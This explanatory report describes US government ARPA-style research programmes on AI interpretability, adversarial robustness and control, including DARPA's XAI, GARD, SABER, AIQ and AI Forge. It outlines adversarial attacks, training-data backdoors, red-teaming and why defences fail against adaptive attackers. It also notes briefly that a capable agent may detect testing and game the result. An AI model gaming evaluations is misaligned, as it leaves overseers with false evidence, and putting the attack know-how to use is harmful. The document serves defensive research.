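# Government plans for ARPA-style research programmes on AI interpretability and robustness

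## How an ARPA-style agency works, and which US bodies fund or test AI

An ARPA-style agency is a public research funder whose programme managers serve fixed terms, design time-limited programmes towards a stated goal, and can stop or redirect the work. The US government created the first such agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, in response to Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The agency, now called DARPA (the D stands for Defense), did early work on the internet and stealth aircraft. Other US departments and other countries have since set up similar agencies.

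Since 2017 DARPA and its counterpart for the intelligence services have applied this approach to two newer problems in AI. Engineers can build AI systems that perform well without being able to explain why a system gave a particular answer, and an attacker can often make these systems fail with small, deliberate changes to their inputs. In June 2026 the US government announced AI Forge, a programme that funds university research on both problems and on keeping AI systems under their operators' control. Britain also has an ARPA-style agency, as well as a government institute that tests AI models and funds research.

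### Four terms

*Interpretability* is research on why an AI system behaves as it does, based on its internal workings or only its behaviour. If a bank's model turns down a loan, for example, interpretability research should let the bank find out whether it did so because of the applicant's income or her postcode.

*Adversarial robustness* is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly under deliberate attack. For example, spammers misspell words and hide text in their messages until one gets through, and a robust filter would keep catching them. Accidental noise, such as blur in a photo or static on a phone line, is a different problem because nobody chooses it to do the most damage.

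In US government plans, *AI control* covers techniques for keeping AI systems within what their operators intend. For example, an assistant might be able to draft a payment but not send it until its owner approves. Many AI safety researchers use the term more narrowly, for measures that would still work if the system were acting against the people in charge of it.

*AI assurance* means producing evidence that a system is reliable and secure enough for a given use. For example, a hospital that wants software to read its X-rays needs test results from its own scanners and patients, because good results on images from elsewhere aren't enough. The evidence can come from any of the other three kinds of work, or from ordinary testing.

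### The agencies

DARPA is a research and development agency within the Department of War, the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025. It describes its mission as creating and preventing technological surprise. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $4.3 billion, and the president has requested $5.0 billion for 2027. Outside teams do the research under contract. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, works in much the same way for the intelligence agencies.

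The National Science Foundation (NSF), founded in 1950, funds basic research across the sciences, much of it at universities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, guidelines and voluntary standards. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, largely through voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. The centre was renamed in autumn 2026, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in government for such testing. The founding documents of AI Forge still use the old name, CAISI.

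### The course of a DARPA programme

A DARPA programme starts with one person, the programme manager. DARPA's *Program Managers* puts the usual stay in the job at under five years, and *Serving as a DARPA PM* (Fisher, 2021) gives the maximum as six, with the leaving date on the manager's badge. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University, did the job from 2011 to 2014. She created HACMS, a programme that cost $80 million over four and a half years. It was a bet that formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification, could protect real vehicles from hackers. The conventional wisdom then was that formal methods worked only on toy problems.

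The new manager first has to turn an idea into a programme. Joshua Elliott, a DARPA manager from 2017 to 2023, said in Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs* that candidates pitch a programme at interview and then, nine times out of ten, run a modified version of it or something else. Managers commonly test their ideas on a list of questions from George Heilmeier, the agency's director in the mid-1970s. The questions cover what the manager is trying to do, stated without jargon; how people do it today and where that falls short; what is new in the approach; who cares; what the risks are; and how much money and time it will take. The last question on Fisher's list is the hardest for AI research: what are the mid-term and final "exams"? The manager then gets thirty minutes to pitch to the agency's leadership and another thirty to answer their questions.

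If the leadership approves, the manager writes a call for proposals, usually in the form of what DARPA calls a Broad Agency Announcement. It sets out the goal, what each team should contribute and how the teams should work together. Government experts help judge the proposals against criteria in the call, the manager decides which to fund, and the office's leaders approve the selection. The winners become *performers*, DARPA's word for the universities, companies and laboratories it pays to do the research.

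Performers fill roles in a programme that has already been designed. Elliott's ASIST programme, which tried to build AI that could understand and coach a small human team, had three such roles. Some performers built the AI agents, others worked on the psychology of teams, and a single team built the test bed inside a virtual game, designed the experiments and ran the evaluations. DARPA therefore paid from the outset for a separate team to measure the other performers' progress.

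The manager then supervises the work in a way few academics will have experienced. Elliott described meetings every six months with as many as 200 people, working-group calls five times a week, and site visits where he spent a whole day on the details of one performer's work. Fisher looked for teams that needed more resources, connections the performers had missed, and approaches that were no longer worth the money. The manager can shift effort away from those approaches. The manager's own superiors intervene much less, generally through an annual review.

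In the final test of DARPA's HACMS programme in 2017, a professional red team (people whose job is to play the attacker) tried to hack a Boeing helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board. DARPA had given the team detailed knowledge of the system and full administrator access to one partition of the mission computer, but they failed to break out of that partition and disrupt the aircraft. In 2021 DARPA invited anyone at the hacker conference DEF CON to break wirelessly into a drone from the same programme, and nobody succeeded. Two failed attacks don't prove that a system is safe against every attack, but they are much stronger evidence than a score that developers report about their own work.

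Fisher had left DARPA three years before the helicopter flew. DARPA's 2016 page *Our Research* lists about 100 managers and roughly 250 active programmes, each lasting three to five years on average. A manager who spends the first year designing a programme will therefore often hand it to a successor. The fixed term creates urgency, but it also means that the person who understands the programme best may leave before it ends.

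The last step is to pass the result to somebody who will use it. DARPA takes research as far as a proof of concept and leaves implementation to what it calls transition partners, such as a military service or a company. Elliott thought the handover needed a different sort of person from the one who devises programmes, someone willing to approach a great many people in the bureaucracy.

### Grants at NSF, measurement at NIST

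Researchers usually propose their own questions to NSF. *How We Make Funding Decisions* describes the usual process. A programme officer checks the proposal and sends it to outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and its broader benefit to society, and NSF aims to answer within six months. Officers may also consider how a project fits with others they fund. But a good interpretability proposal need not share data, software or a deadline with any other, and the funded projects are not tested as a group at the end. Fisher said that reading proposals at DARPA felt very different from reviewing for NSF, because her programme's success depended on the ones she picked.

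The contrast between NSF and DARPA is getting less sharp. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that in December 2025 NSF cut its usual minimum from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, and in some cases only one of them has to come from outside the foundation. NSF has kept its review criteria but given programme officers more latitude. In September 2026 Brian Stone, the official performing the duties of NSF's director, announced more prizes, more funding that depends on technical milestones, and "Golden Tickets" that let one reviewer champion a proposal the panel might turn down. But Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, said that where NSF directs research, it will set the objective and leave the method to the scientists. DARPA managers, by contrast, make decisions about method when they drop a failing approach.

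Ending work early is also more delicate at NSF. A White House proposal of May 2026 would have let agencies end active grants at any time based on agency priorities, and would have given political appointees the power to approve grants. van Deelen (2026), in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, reported in November that the foundation had retreated from its plan to do the same. The power to end grants resembles a DARPA manager's on paper, but the grounds differ. DARPA's performers know from the start that a manager will follow their technical progress closely and may end work that isn't delivering, whereas a grant holder under the White House proposal could lose funding for successful research because priorities had changed.

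NIST's work succeeds when others adopt its methods and standards, whereas an ARPA-style agency aims for breakthroughs. NIST (2026) listed testing, guidelines and standards among its AI activities, with CAISI working alongside an older unit, the Information Technology Laboratory. An institute like this has no stake in the success of a funding agency's programme, so it can provide the independent measurements the agency lacks. However, it has no comparable budget to commission research on the weaknesses it finds.

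### Other transactions

ARPA-style agencies also get some of their speed from how they sign agreements. US agencies normally buy things under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long set of standard terms, and award grants under separate rules. An *other transaction* is a federal agreement exempt from most of these rules. The two sides negotiate the terms from scratch, including who owns the intellectual property and what accounts the recipient must keep. In 1989 Congress gave DARPA the authority to use other transactions, making it the first defence body to have it. Congress later made the authority permanent and extended it to the whole Department of Defense.

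Agencies use other transaction agreements to reach organisations that don't normally work for the military. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, lists what deters such organisations: worries about intellectual property, the time it takes to award a contract, and the need to set up an accounting system just for the government. An AI company with commercial secrets to protect would probably share these concerns, as would a university team that wants to start work within weeks.

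The Department of Defense committed $1.8 billion through other transactions for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in 2024. About half of the prototype money between 2021 and 2024 went through consortia, which are groups of companies, universities and nonprofits run for the government by a management organisation, typically itself a nonprofit. GAO's totals include spending on headsets and weapon systems but exclude research agreements, the kind closest to university work on AI. Its warning that freedom from the standard rules brings a risk of less accountability and transparency also applies to research. The department could not tell how many of its prototypes had led to ordinary production contracts.

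### When the model works, and whether AI safety research fits

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, found that the essentials of the ARPA model are administrative flexibility and giving the people who run programmes the authority to design them, select projects and manage those projects actively. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) similarly describes a flat organisation that trusts its managers to take risks. According to Azoulay and colleagues, the model suits research that serves a mission, in a technology at an early stage where a lot of effort still brings little improvement in performance, and in a system so inefficient that promising ideas don't find funding or users without help.

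This argument rests on the history and organisation of a few agencies, so it can't show how the same problems would have fared under ordinary grants. Testimony from former managers can also use a loose definition of success. Elliott told Statecraft that very few DARPA programmes fail completely, because even those that miss their goal tend to advance the field. That may well be true, but by that standard almost any research programme would be at least a partial success. More usefully, he said that a defence agency has a built-in customer with a large budget, and that it has a clear mission, which tells managers which risks to take. He added that people who had worked at a short-lived ARPA for homeland security blamed much of its collapse on the lack of a clear mission.

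AI safety research meets some of these conditions better than others. Robustness offers the clearest technical goals, because a funder can name an attack and ask for a system that keeps working under it. Interpretability goals are harder to define, because "understanding" a model could mean many things. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for university teams that want to join the programme, narrows the meaning by asking for methods that let operators predict, explain and audit a model's behaviour, and an evaluator can at least check the predictions.

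The research also has two identifiable groups of users. The first is DARPA's built-in customer, the military and intelligence agencies, which will operate AI systems and need to know when to trust them. The second is the frontier AI companies, which are best placed to build new safeguards into the most capable models but have no duty to adopt what DARPA funds. The guide acknowledges this indirectly, since one of its aims is to make the research low-risk enough that the companies will invest in it themselves.

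DARPA also argues that the companies neglect the military's problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial return. DARPA is justifying its own programme here, and the argument is stronger for some of the work than for the rest. Few commercial customers need an AI agent that can move between levels of classified information without leaking any, but many need a chatbot that strangers can't hijack, so companies have their own reasons to pay for that work.

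The ARPA model fits AI research worst on measurement. HACMS could have a convincing final exam because its engineers had a specification to check the software against, and because helicopter software behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Nobody can write a full specification for "do what the operator intends". As DARPA acknowledges in the guide, today's fixed benchmarks also do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in real use, and a capable agent may learn that it is being tested and game the result. A manager who takes Heilmeier's last question seriously may therefore have to fund work on designing the exam as well as the research it will assess. The last challenge in each of AI Forge's three research areas concerns evaluation.

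AI can also change faster than a research programme. Elliott spent $10 million to $12 million over four years on a system that used older language-processing techniques to extract cause-and-effect knowledge for analysts. Large language models arrived while the programme was still running, so he replaced most of what his performers had built with a language model that had some extra training. It worked just as well at the first attempt, and in some cases a lot better. His authority to make that switch mid-programme is an advantage of the ARPA approach, but the switch could not recover the time already spent. For AI Forge, DARPA plans to revise the list of research problems every six months.

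## DARPA's Explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

In August 2016 DARPA asked researchers for AI systems that could explain their actions to users. The resulting programme, Explainable AI (XAI), ran from May 2017 to 2021. It is close to a completed trial of the ARPA model on interpretability, although DARPA deliberately used the word "explainable" instead.

The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes two people the research should help. One is an intelligence analyst who needs to know why software that sifts large amounts of data recommended a particular activity for investigation. The other is a test operator who tries out an autonomous system and has to decide how to use it in future missions. Both systems were likely to depend on deep learning, which tended to be the most accurate method but the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which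 reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easy to follow but usually less accurate. DARPA wanted a range of methods between these extremes, so that later developers could choose how much accuracy, if any, to give up for an explanation.

### The teams and the money

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, described the work in summer 2019, about halfway through. David Gunning was the programme manager. Eleven teams, led by universities and companies, were building complete systems, each with an explainable model and an explanation interface, which presents the explanation to the user through text, pictures or dialogue. DARPA wanted the same team to build both because it expected breakthroughs to come from the right combination of machine learning and interface design. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition,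 studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the systems for the government.

DARPA offered contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions for this work, but no grants. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the programme in fiscal year 2018, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. Michigan Tech's project on the psychology team was much smaller, at $255,000 over four years, according to the university's *DARPA Research Mentioned in AI Magazine Article* (2019).

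The development teams took different approaches. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, matched individual units in a neural network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could report that it had labelled an object a bicycle because the object had two wheels and handlebars. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas instead built models with a more readable structure, from a family that includes decision trees. Charles River Analytics, another company, experimented on an existing model by adding or removing things in its surroundings to see which changed its decisions.

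### Explanations for users and accounts of the mechanism

Gunning and Aha defined explainable AI as a system that should explain its rationale to a human user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and give the user a sense of how it will behave in future. They preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" because they wanted to draw on the psychology of explanation as well as on computer science. An explanation in this sense succeeds if the user then knows when to rely on the system.

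Research on a model's internal mechanisms instead tries to identify the computations that produced the output. A correct account of them might involve thousands of interacting features and be useless to an analyst with only ten minutes to read it. Early rule-based AI programs also had this problem. They could print a trace of every step in their reasoning, but users found the traces hard to understand.

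An explanation can also help an operator without describing the mechanism. DARPA suggested in 2016 that a team might train a second network to generate explanations for the first, or use story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning plausibly. Such explanations may be good enough for an operator who only needs to make better choices in situations like those already tested, but they are a poor way to look for a hidden fault, because a plausible story can leave the fault out. AI Forge's "operational interpretability" is also meant for operators, so it raises the same question of whether an explanation that helps them describes the mechanism.

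### How DARPA measured success

DARPA evaluated the programme through a series of experiments on people. Gunning and Aha thought automatic measures of explainability would be convenient, but they saw no substitute for observing whether explanations helped users.

The design had four conditions. Participants did a task with a system that explained every decision, the same system without explanations, a version with partial explanations, or a standard non-explainable system. Comparing the system with and without its explanations isolates their effect. The partial version indicates which parts of the explanation matter, and the standard system is a baseline for judging whether the redesign reduced accuracy.

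The researchers then measured several things:

- how satisfied users were with the explanation
- how well users understood the system, including whether they could predict what it would do in a new situation
- how well users did the task
- whether users trusted the system when it deserved it and doubted it when it didn't.

User satisfaction is less informative than a user's ability to predict the system's failures, because a satisfied user may still be quite wrong about the system. In its call, DARPA also listed a harder goal, letting users find and correct the system's mistakes, but acknowledged that this was beyond most machine learning of the time.

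Two parts of the plan became looser between 2016 and 2019. In 2016 DARPA intended the government evaluator to set common test problems for all the teams in the second phase, but by summer 2019 Gunning and Aha were writing that the developers and the evaluator would choose the problems together. The 2016 plan also called for the psychologists to deliver a computational model, in effect a program that would predict how well an explanation would work. Gunning and Aha's schedule listed a "theoretical model" of explanation instead.

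Both changes had drawbacks. A working computational model would have let teams screen their explanations without recruiting new participants each time. Common problems would have made it easier to tell which team's approach was better, since results from a video game are hard to compare with those from a photo classifier. The psychologists' work did produce other useful things, including measures for the experiments. A long literature review for the programme, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), has a chapter on testing with human participants.

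### What the user studies found

Matt Turek was managing the programme by its last year. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, he counted 12,700 participants across the programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video.

Participants preferred AI systems that explained their decisions, but the explanations did not always improve their performance. Explanations helped only when the task was difficult enough to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of working through an explanation could also make people perform worse.

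In the Charles River team's final study, explanations worked well. For *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), Druce, Niehaus and colleagues recruited people who had played the strategy video game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In a small custom version, each player defended a base with two squads of five marines against waves of three enemies. Players could control both squads or hand one to an AI. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it performed badly in about a third of the waves. One rule they planted made it fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

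Druce and colleagues compared how players did alone, with the AI before any explanation, and with the AI after studying explanations of its past actions. Players who had seen the explanations understood the AI better and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without the explanations. Players often used what they had learned, for instance by luring enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the AI would keep working.

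This result is about as good as DARPA could have hoped for, but the conditions were favourable. The planted faults were short rules, which suit short explanations. An experimenter also taught each participant to use the interface and had them read explanations aloud and reflect on them. The team's first attempt used a more complicated version of the game and had limited success. Participants had about an hour with the explanations, which was far too little time to cover everything the AI might do.

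Some players also rejected correct explanations that they had understood, because no human would fail in that way. Others treated the AI as a person and said it was scared of the big enemies. One player thought it was controlling its marines individually and going for the largest enemy, when its behaviour was much simpler. Stark examples of good and bad play helped to correct these beliefs, but the beliefs were surprisingly persistent.

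Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tested a different kind of explanation on radiologists. Their system classified medical images by whether they showed a collapsed lung, and explained each decision with examples of what it had learned, chosen to teach the user as effectively as possible. According to Turek, the radiologists were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition itself. They had evidently learned something about the algorithm, but being able to predict its answers does not necessarily lead to better diagnoses, which matter more to patients.

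### An agent with nothing to explain

Before their work on StarCraft, Druce and colleagues had tried to explain an AI agent trained on Amidar, a 1980s arcade game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to play intelligently, moving towards an enemy and turning down a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted an explanation such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which they could check by removing the enemy and seeing whether the agent still went west.

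The agent's responses to such changes made no sense. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect the agent instead of their explanation software. They tried the game with fewer enemies, with parts of the board already filled in, and with the player in a different place. The agent's score fell sharply each time. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for dodging, so there was no reason behind the move for the software to report.

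The agent's ordinary game scores had not revealed this. A second network trained to produce plausible explanations might well have given the incorrect one, that the agent was avoiding the enemy. The failed explanation was therefore more useful than a convincing one would have been, at least to the system's developers.

Other projects also benefited developers. DARPA had designed the programme around end users, but some of its clearest gains went to people who already understood AI. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley compared the evidence an image classifier used for a decision with what it had seen in training. Turek reported that this raised the classifier's accuracy on bird pictures from 82.3% to 85.0%, with smaller gains for dogs and aircraft. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helped people find backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a classifier give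 a wrong answer. A person using the tool outperformed the automated detectors available in September 2020.

### Later evidence on whether explanations help

Other researchers in the field tested their methods on people much less often. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers with human evaluations from the previous five years, and found that such evaluations were still rather sparse and made hardly any use of cognitive or social science, which DARPA had paid a team to supply. MIT Lincoln Laboratory also reported that researchers often don't test explainable AI on humans.

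More recent work casts doubt on user satisfaction, one of the measures researchers use most. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an AI assistant that taught people chess concepts. They found that most explanations increase user satisfaction, whatever their quality or correctness. They argue for explanations that people can act on, and for evaluations that measure more than satisfaction.

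The chess finding weakens the XAI programme's result that users prefer systems with explanations, since they might have liked bad explanations too. It weakens the StarCraft study much less, because that study measured scores and understanding. People's approval seems to be a weak guide to whether an explanation is true. Some StarCraft players dismissed true explanations that sounded strange, and the chess learners were generally happier when given an explanation, even a wrong one.

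### What lasted and what language models overtook

According to the programme's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA planned to leave a library of software modules for defence and commercial developers. A public toolkit site, XAITK, has remained online since the programme ended. The experimental methods have probably stayed more useful than the software, especially the practice of asking users to predict what a system will do. Turek had already moved on to the related problem of how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer. He proposed comparing an AI's responses with those of a range of human decision-makers.

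Large language models have superseded much of the programme's other work. In 2016 the complaint was that machine learning systems couldn't explain their decisions, and several teams worked hard to get a network to produce a single sentence about its own. A language model now gives a fluent reason for almost anything on request. The difficulty now is finding out whether that reason reflects how the model reached its answer, and the chess study suggests that users won't reliably notice when it doesn't.

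The prototypes also date from when a university team could train a competitive system itself and redesign it to be easier to interpret. Few teams can do that with a frontier model. Methods that only require changing a model's inputs and observing its behaviour, like the check that exposed the Amidar agent, are easier to apply to frontier models.

DARPA defined its main goal by what a user should be able to do, and that goal still applies although the technology has changed. Whether an operator can predict when the system will fail is as sensible a question for a language model as it was for a StarCraft agent. The toolkits and the search for a compromise between decision trees and deep networks depended much more on the AI of 2016. But a goal framed only around users is incomplete, because a persuasive but false explanation can satisfy them and may even help them for a while. A funder setting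 such a goal today would need to require that explanations also pass a test against the model's actual behaviour, and to make that test practical enough to repeat whenever the model changes.

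## DARPA's GARD programme and its successors: research on resisting attacks

An operator who has learned when an AI system fails by accident may still be unprepared for deliberate attacks. In February 2019, while XAI was still running, DARPA asked researchers to work on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a new programme that paid for defences against adversaries who alter a system's inputs, such as photos, or tamper with its training data. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would still have recognised it easily. IARPA's TrojAI programme worked on finding the hidden triggers that tampering with training data can leave in a model.

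DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes an arms race that the defenders seemed to be losing. Researchers had published dozens of attacks and defences, and newer attacks needed less and less knowledge of the target. Some theoretical work suggested that attacks on deep neural networks were inevitable. DARPA therefore sought defences against whole classes of threat and refused to fund research that dealt only with specific attacks.

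### Dates, money and teams

DARPA planned for GARD to run for 48 months from December 2019. Hava Siegelmann managed the programme at its launch, and Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, was leading it by 2021. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024, when the work was due to wind down, and nothing for 2025. Intel, which led one team with Georgia Tech, described its four-year project as a multimillion-dollar effort.

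Draper said in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the programme had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the algorithms, while IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing.

The programme had three strands:

- **Theory.** Researchers looked for the factors that make a system vulnerable, and for limits on how well a defence could perform given the threat and the computing power available.
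- **Defences.** Every team had to protect systems that analyse still images, and also systems for audio, video or both.
- **A shared testbed.** One team was to build software for testing everyone's defences against a common library of attacks.

An organisation chosen to work on theory or defences could not also build the testbed, so that nobody would create the test for their own research. A government evaluator designed the scenarios and ran the tests. At least one test in each phase had to take place in the physical world.

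### Accuracy under attack

Accuracy normally means the share of typical inputs that a system gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it gets right when an adversary has tampered with them. Suppose a system has to label 100 photos, and the evaluator counts the correct labels in four conditions:

| Condition | DARPA's symbol | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | N | 90 |
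| Attack, no defence | P | 10 |
| Attack, best-known existing defence | B | 35 |
| Attack, new defence | M | 70 |

The attack reduces the undefended system's correct labels by 80, and the new defence restores 60 of them. DARPA called the fraction restored, (M − P) / (N − P), the defence figure of merit. Here it is 60 / 80, or 0.75, and a perfect defence would score 1. Another measure, (M − P) / (B − P), compares the new defence with the existing one. The existing defence restores 25 labels, so this ratio is 60 / 25, or 2.4.

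For images, DARPA's targets for the two measures rose from 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase to 0.7 and 2 in the second, and then to 0.95 and 3 in the third. The imaginary defence would pass the second phase. To pass the third, the system would have to label more than 86 photos correctly under attack, when it labelled only 90 correctly without an attack. This was a very ambitious target for a field in which some theorists thought successful attacks were inevitable.

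DARPA's final target for sound and video was for new defences to recover 100 times as much of the accuracy lost to attacks as existing defences did. If an attack reduces the number of correct answers by 80 in every 100, a new defence can meet this target only if the existing one recovers less than one correct answer. The target therefore depended on existing defences being nearly useless, which was plausible in 2019 because most researchers had worked on still images.

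DARPA also warned about a simpler measure, the gap between normal accuracy and accuracy under attack with the defence switched on. If a weak attack lowered accuracy only from 90% to 85%, a defence that did nothing would leave a gap of five points, which looks impressive. The figure of merit avoids this problem because a defence that recovers no accuracy scores zero.

However, even the figure of merit is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Suppose an attacker studies the new defence, changes approach and reduces the defended system's correct labels from 70 to 14. The defence now recovers four of the 80 lost labels, and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.05 although the defence has not changed.

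### Why defences failed when attackers adapted

Many published defences failed after their developers had tested them mainly against existing attacks, which were not designed to get round them. A defence could block one way of exploiting a weakness while leaving the weakness in the model. DARPA (2021) reported that developers often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, then found that it could not withstand even minor deviations. An attacker who knows the defence needs to find only one such deviation, so the defender has to anticipate them all.

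The most principled defence available in 2019 was adversarial training, in which inputs are altered to fool the model as it learns. It aims to keep the model accurate under any small enough change to the input, however the attacker finds it. GARD used a defence of this type as a baseline. But adversarial training was slow, and it protected a model only against changes that were small by one chosen measure, so an attacker could still succeed with changes that were small by another.

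GARD's testing rules only partly accounted for attackers who adapt to a defence. DARPA relied on published attacks and did not allow performers to invent new ones for their research. The testbed team would add attacks as other researchers published them, and performers would have ample notice of the scenarios before an evaluation. These rules made the teams' results easier to compare, but they left out attackers who design a new attack against a particular defence. The third phase came closer because it included attackers with full knowledge of the model, which can make a general method much more effective, but it was still a less demanding test than the red team's attack on the HACMS helicopter.

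### What GARD delivered

The main product of the testing strand was Armory, a software testbed that runs a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Researchers can alter a scenario to check whether a defence that did well still does. Armory draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences that predates GARD. GARD researchers added datasets and evaluation methods to it. Draper described ART as the tool for people building AI systems and Armory as the one for people testing them, including systems their organisation has bought.

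GARD also produced APRICOT, a dataset for testing object detectors against physical attacks, and a set of "test dummies" from Google Research. The dummies are defences that Google's researchers knew to be broken, each representing a common idea. Researchers can practise finding out why they fail before evaluating their own work. This was sensible because developers in the field kept overrating their defences.

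DARPA made all of this freely available. Draper argued that a city full of hacked private cars would be a national security problem even if every military system were safe. He also thought Silicon Valley had done too little on defences because most of its AI, such as film recommendation, was not yet safety-critical. DARPA also passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which can adapt them for military use. That office was an unusually convenient partner for the handover because its job is to speed up the adoption of AI across the department.

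The programme did not deliver the guarantee in its name. Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, told an audience in March 2024 that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses". This may well be true, but the best defence in a weak field can still recover far less than 95% of the lost accuracy. The programme's web page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the testbed, toolbox, dataset and training material but gives no scores against the 2019 targets.

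Draper did not expect any single defence to stay perfect, so he hoped developers would build on ART so that when someone invented a new attack, others would quickly write a defence that everyone could download. Ordinary computer security works in much the same way. The aim is realistic, but the work never ends. A four-year programme can start such a community but cannot fund it indefinitely.

### AIQ: predicting what a model can do

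DARPA has since taken up parts of the problem in three other programmes. In its call for one of them, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ, 2024), DARPA asks whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. AIQ covers capabilities in general, not only performance under attack.

The call divides this question into three levels. The first is to predict how a model will do on specific problems it has not faced, with a target of coming within 5% of the actual test result. The second is to do the same for whole classes of problems, such as those that need a particular language skill. The third and hardest is to work out which model design will suit a given class, ideally before anyone trains the model. As in GARD, some teams develop the theory and others test it, and no organisation can do both.

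The mathematical tools suggested in the call include Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes. Suppose a spam filter gives a message a score of 0.8 and blocks anything above 0.5. If a change to the message can never move the score by more than three times the size of the change, then no change smaller than 0.1 can get the message through. This holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet, which testing alone cannot establish. However, somebody has to decide how to measure the size of a change, and the limit does not rule out attacks that rewrite the whole message, a gap that adversarial training shares.

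Meeting AIQ's 5% target would guarantee less than this kind of proof does. A model might get 90% of a set of questions right, exactly as the theory predicted, but an attacker would still choose questions from the other 10%. An accurate prediction of average performance helps a commander decide whether to use a system, but it gives little assurance against an enemy who looks for the cases where the system fails.

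AIQ appears fairly small. DARPA told bidders to plan for programme meetings of 40 people, far fewer than attended the meetings Elliott described. It planned two 18-month phases and told bidders to budget for a January 2025 start. On that schedule, the second phase runs from July 2026 to January 2028.

### SABER: attacking systems in the field

The SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) assesses how vulnerable military AI is outside the laboratory. When the programme opened in March 2025, DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) pointed out that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks under conditions they fully controlled. A real enemy might know little about the system and have no access to its data. Laboratory results could therefore exaggerate the danger, but they could also understate it, because an enemy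 can combine an attack on the model with ordinary hacking.

SABER funds the attackers that GARD lacked. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency will combine the winning teams into a single AI red team, so a group that specialises in hacking can win a place without knowing how to fool a camera. In their questions, bidders mention two test systems: an autonomous ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance), and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider several sensors at once. DARPA will also vary how much the attackers know about a system, to see what difference that knowledge makes.

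Part of this work was only starting in 2026. BAE Systems received a contract of about $3.9 million dated 1 February 2026, almost eleven months after the call, according to an award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). The contract reimburses BAE's costs because the research is too uncertain for a fixed price.

SABER's results will probably be harder to share than GARD's because they could include ways to defeat vehicles the army intends to use. GARD excluded attacks on military systems, and Draper wanted the openness that had helped cryptographers improve their methods. SABER can give the military much better evidence about its own systems, but outside researchers may learn little from it.

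### CLARA: learning combined with reasoning

DARPA's CLARA programme combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. A person or another program can check each step, which is impossible with the millions of calculations inside a neural network. DARPA offers up to $2 million per team and requires the software to be open source.

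This approach could stop a system from breaking a rule its designers had written down, but it helps less when an attacker fools the part that learns. If an image classifier labels a tank as a school bus, the reasoning software can apply its rules about school buses perfectly and still reach a disastrous conclusion. The designers would have to give the software another way to check the label, such as a second sensor or a rule about where school buses are likely to be.

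### From general defences to better tests

GARD's most durable products are its tools for testing defences, although DARPA had called the defences themselves the heart of the programme. A testbed stays useful when someone publishes a better attack, because the new attack can be added to it, while a defence can lose most of its value. GARD may have reduced the problem of attacks for developers who use its tools, but it did not solve that problem. Its successors address narrower questions about how well a model will perform, how an enemy could defeat a particular vehicle, or which conclusions software can check.

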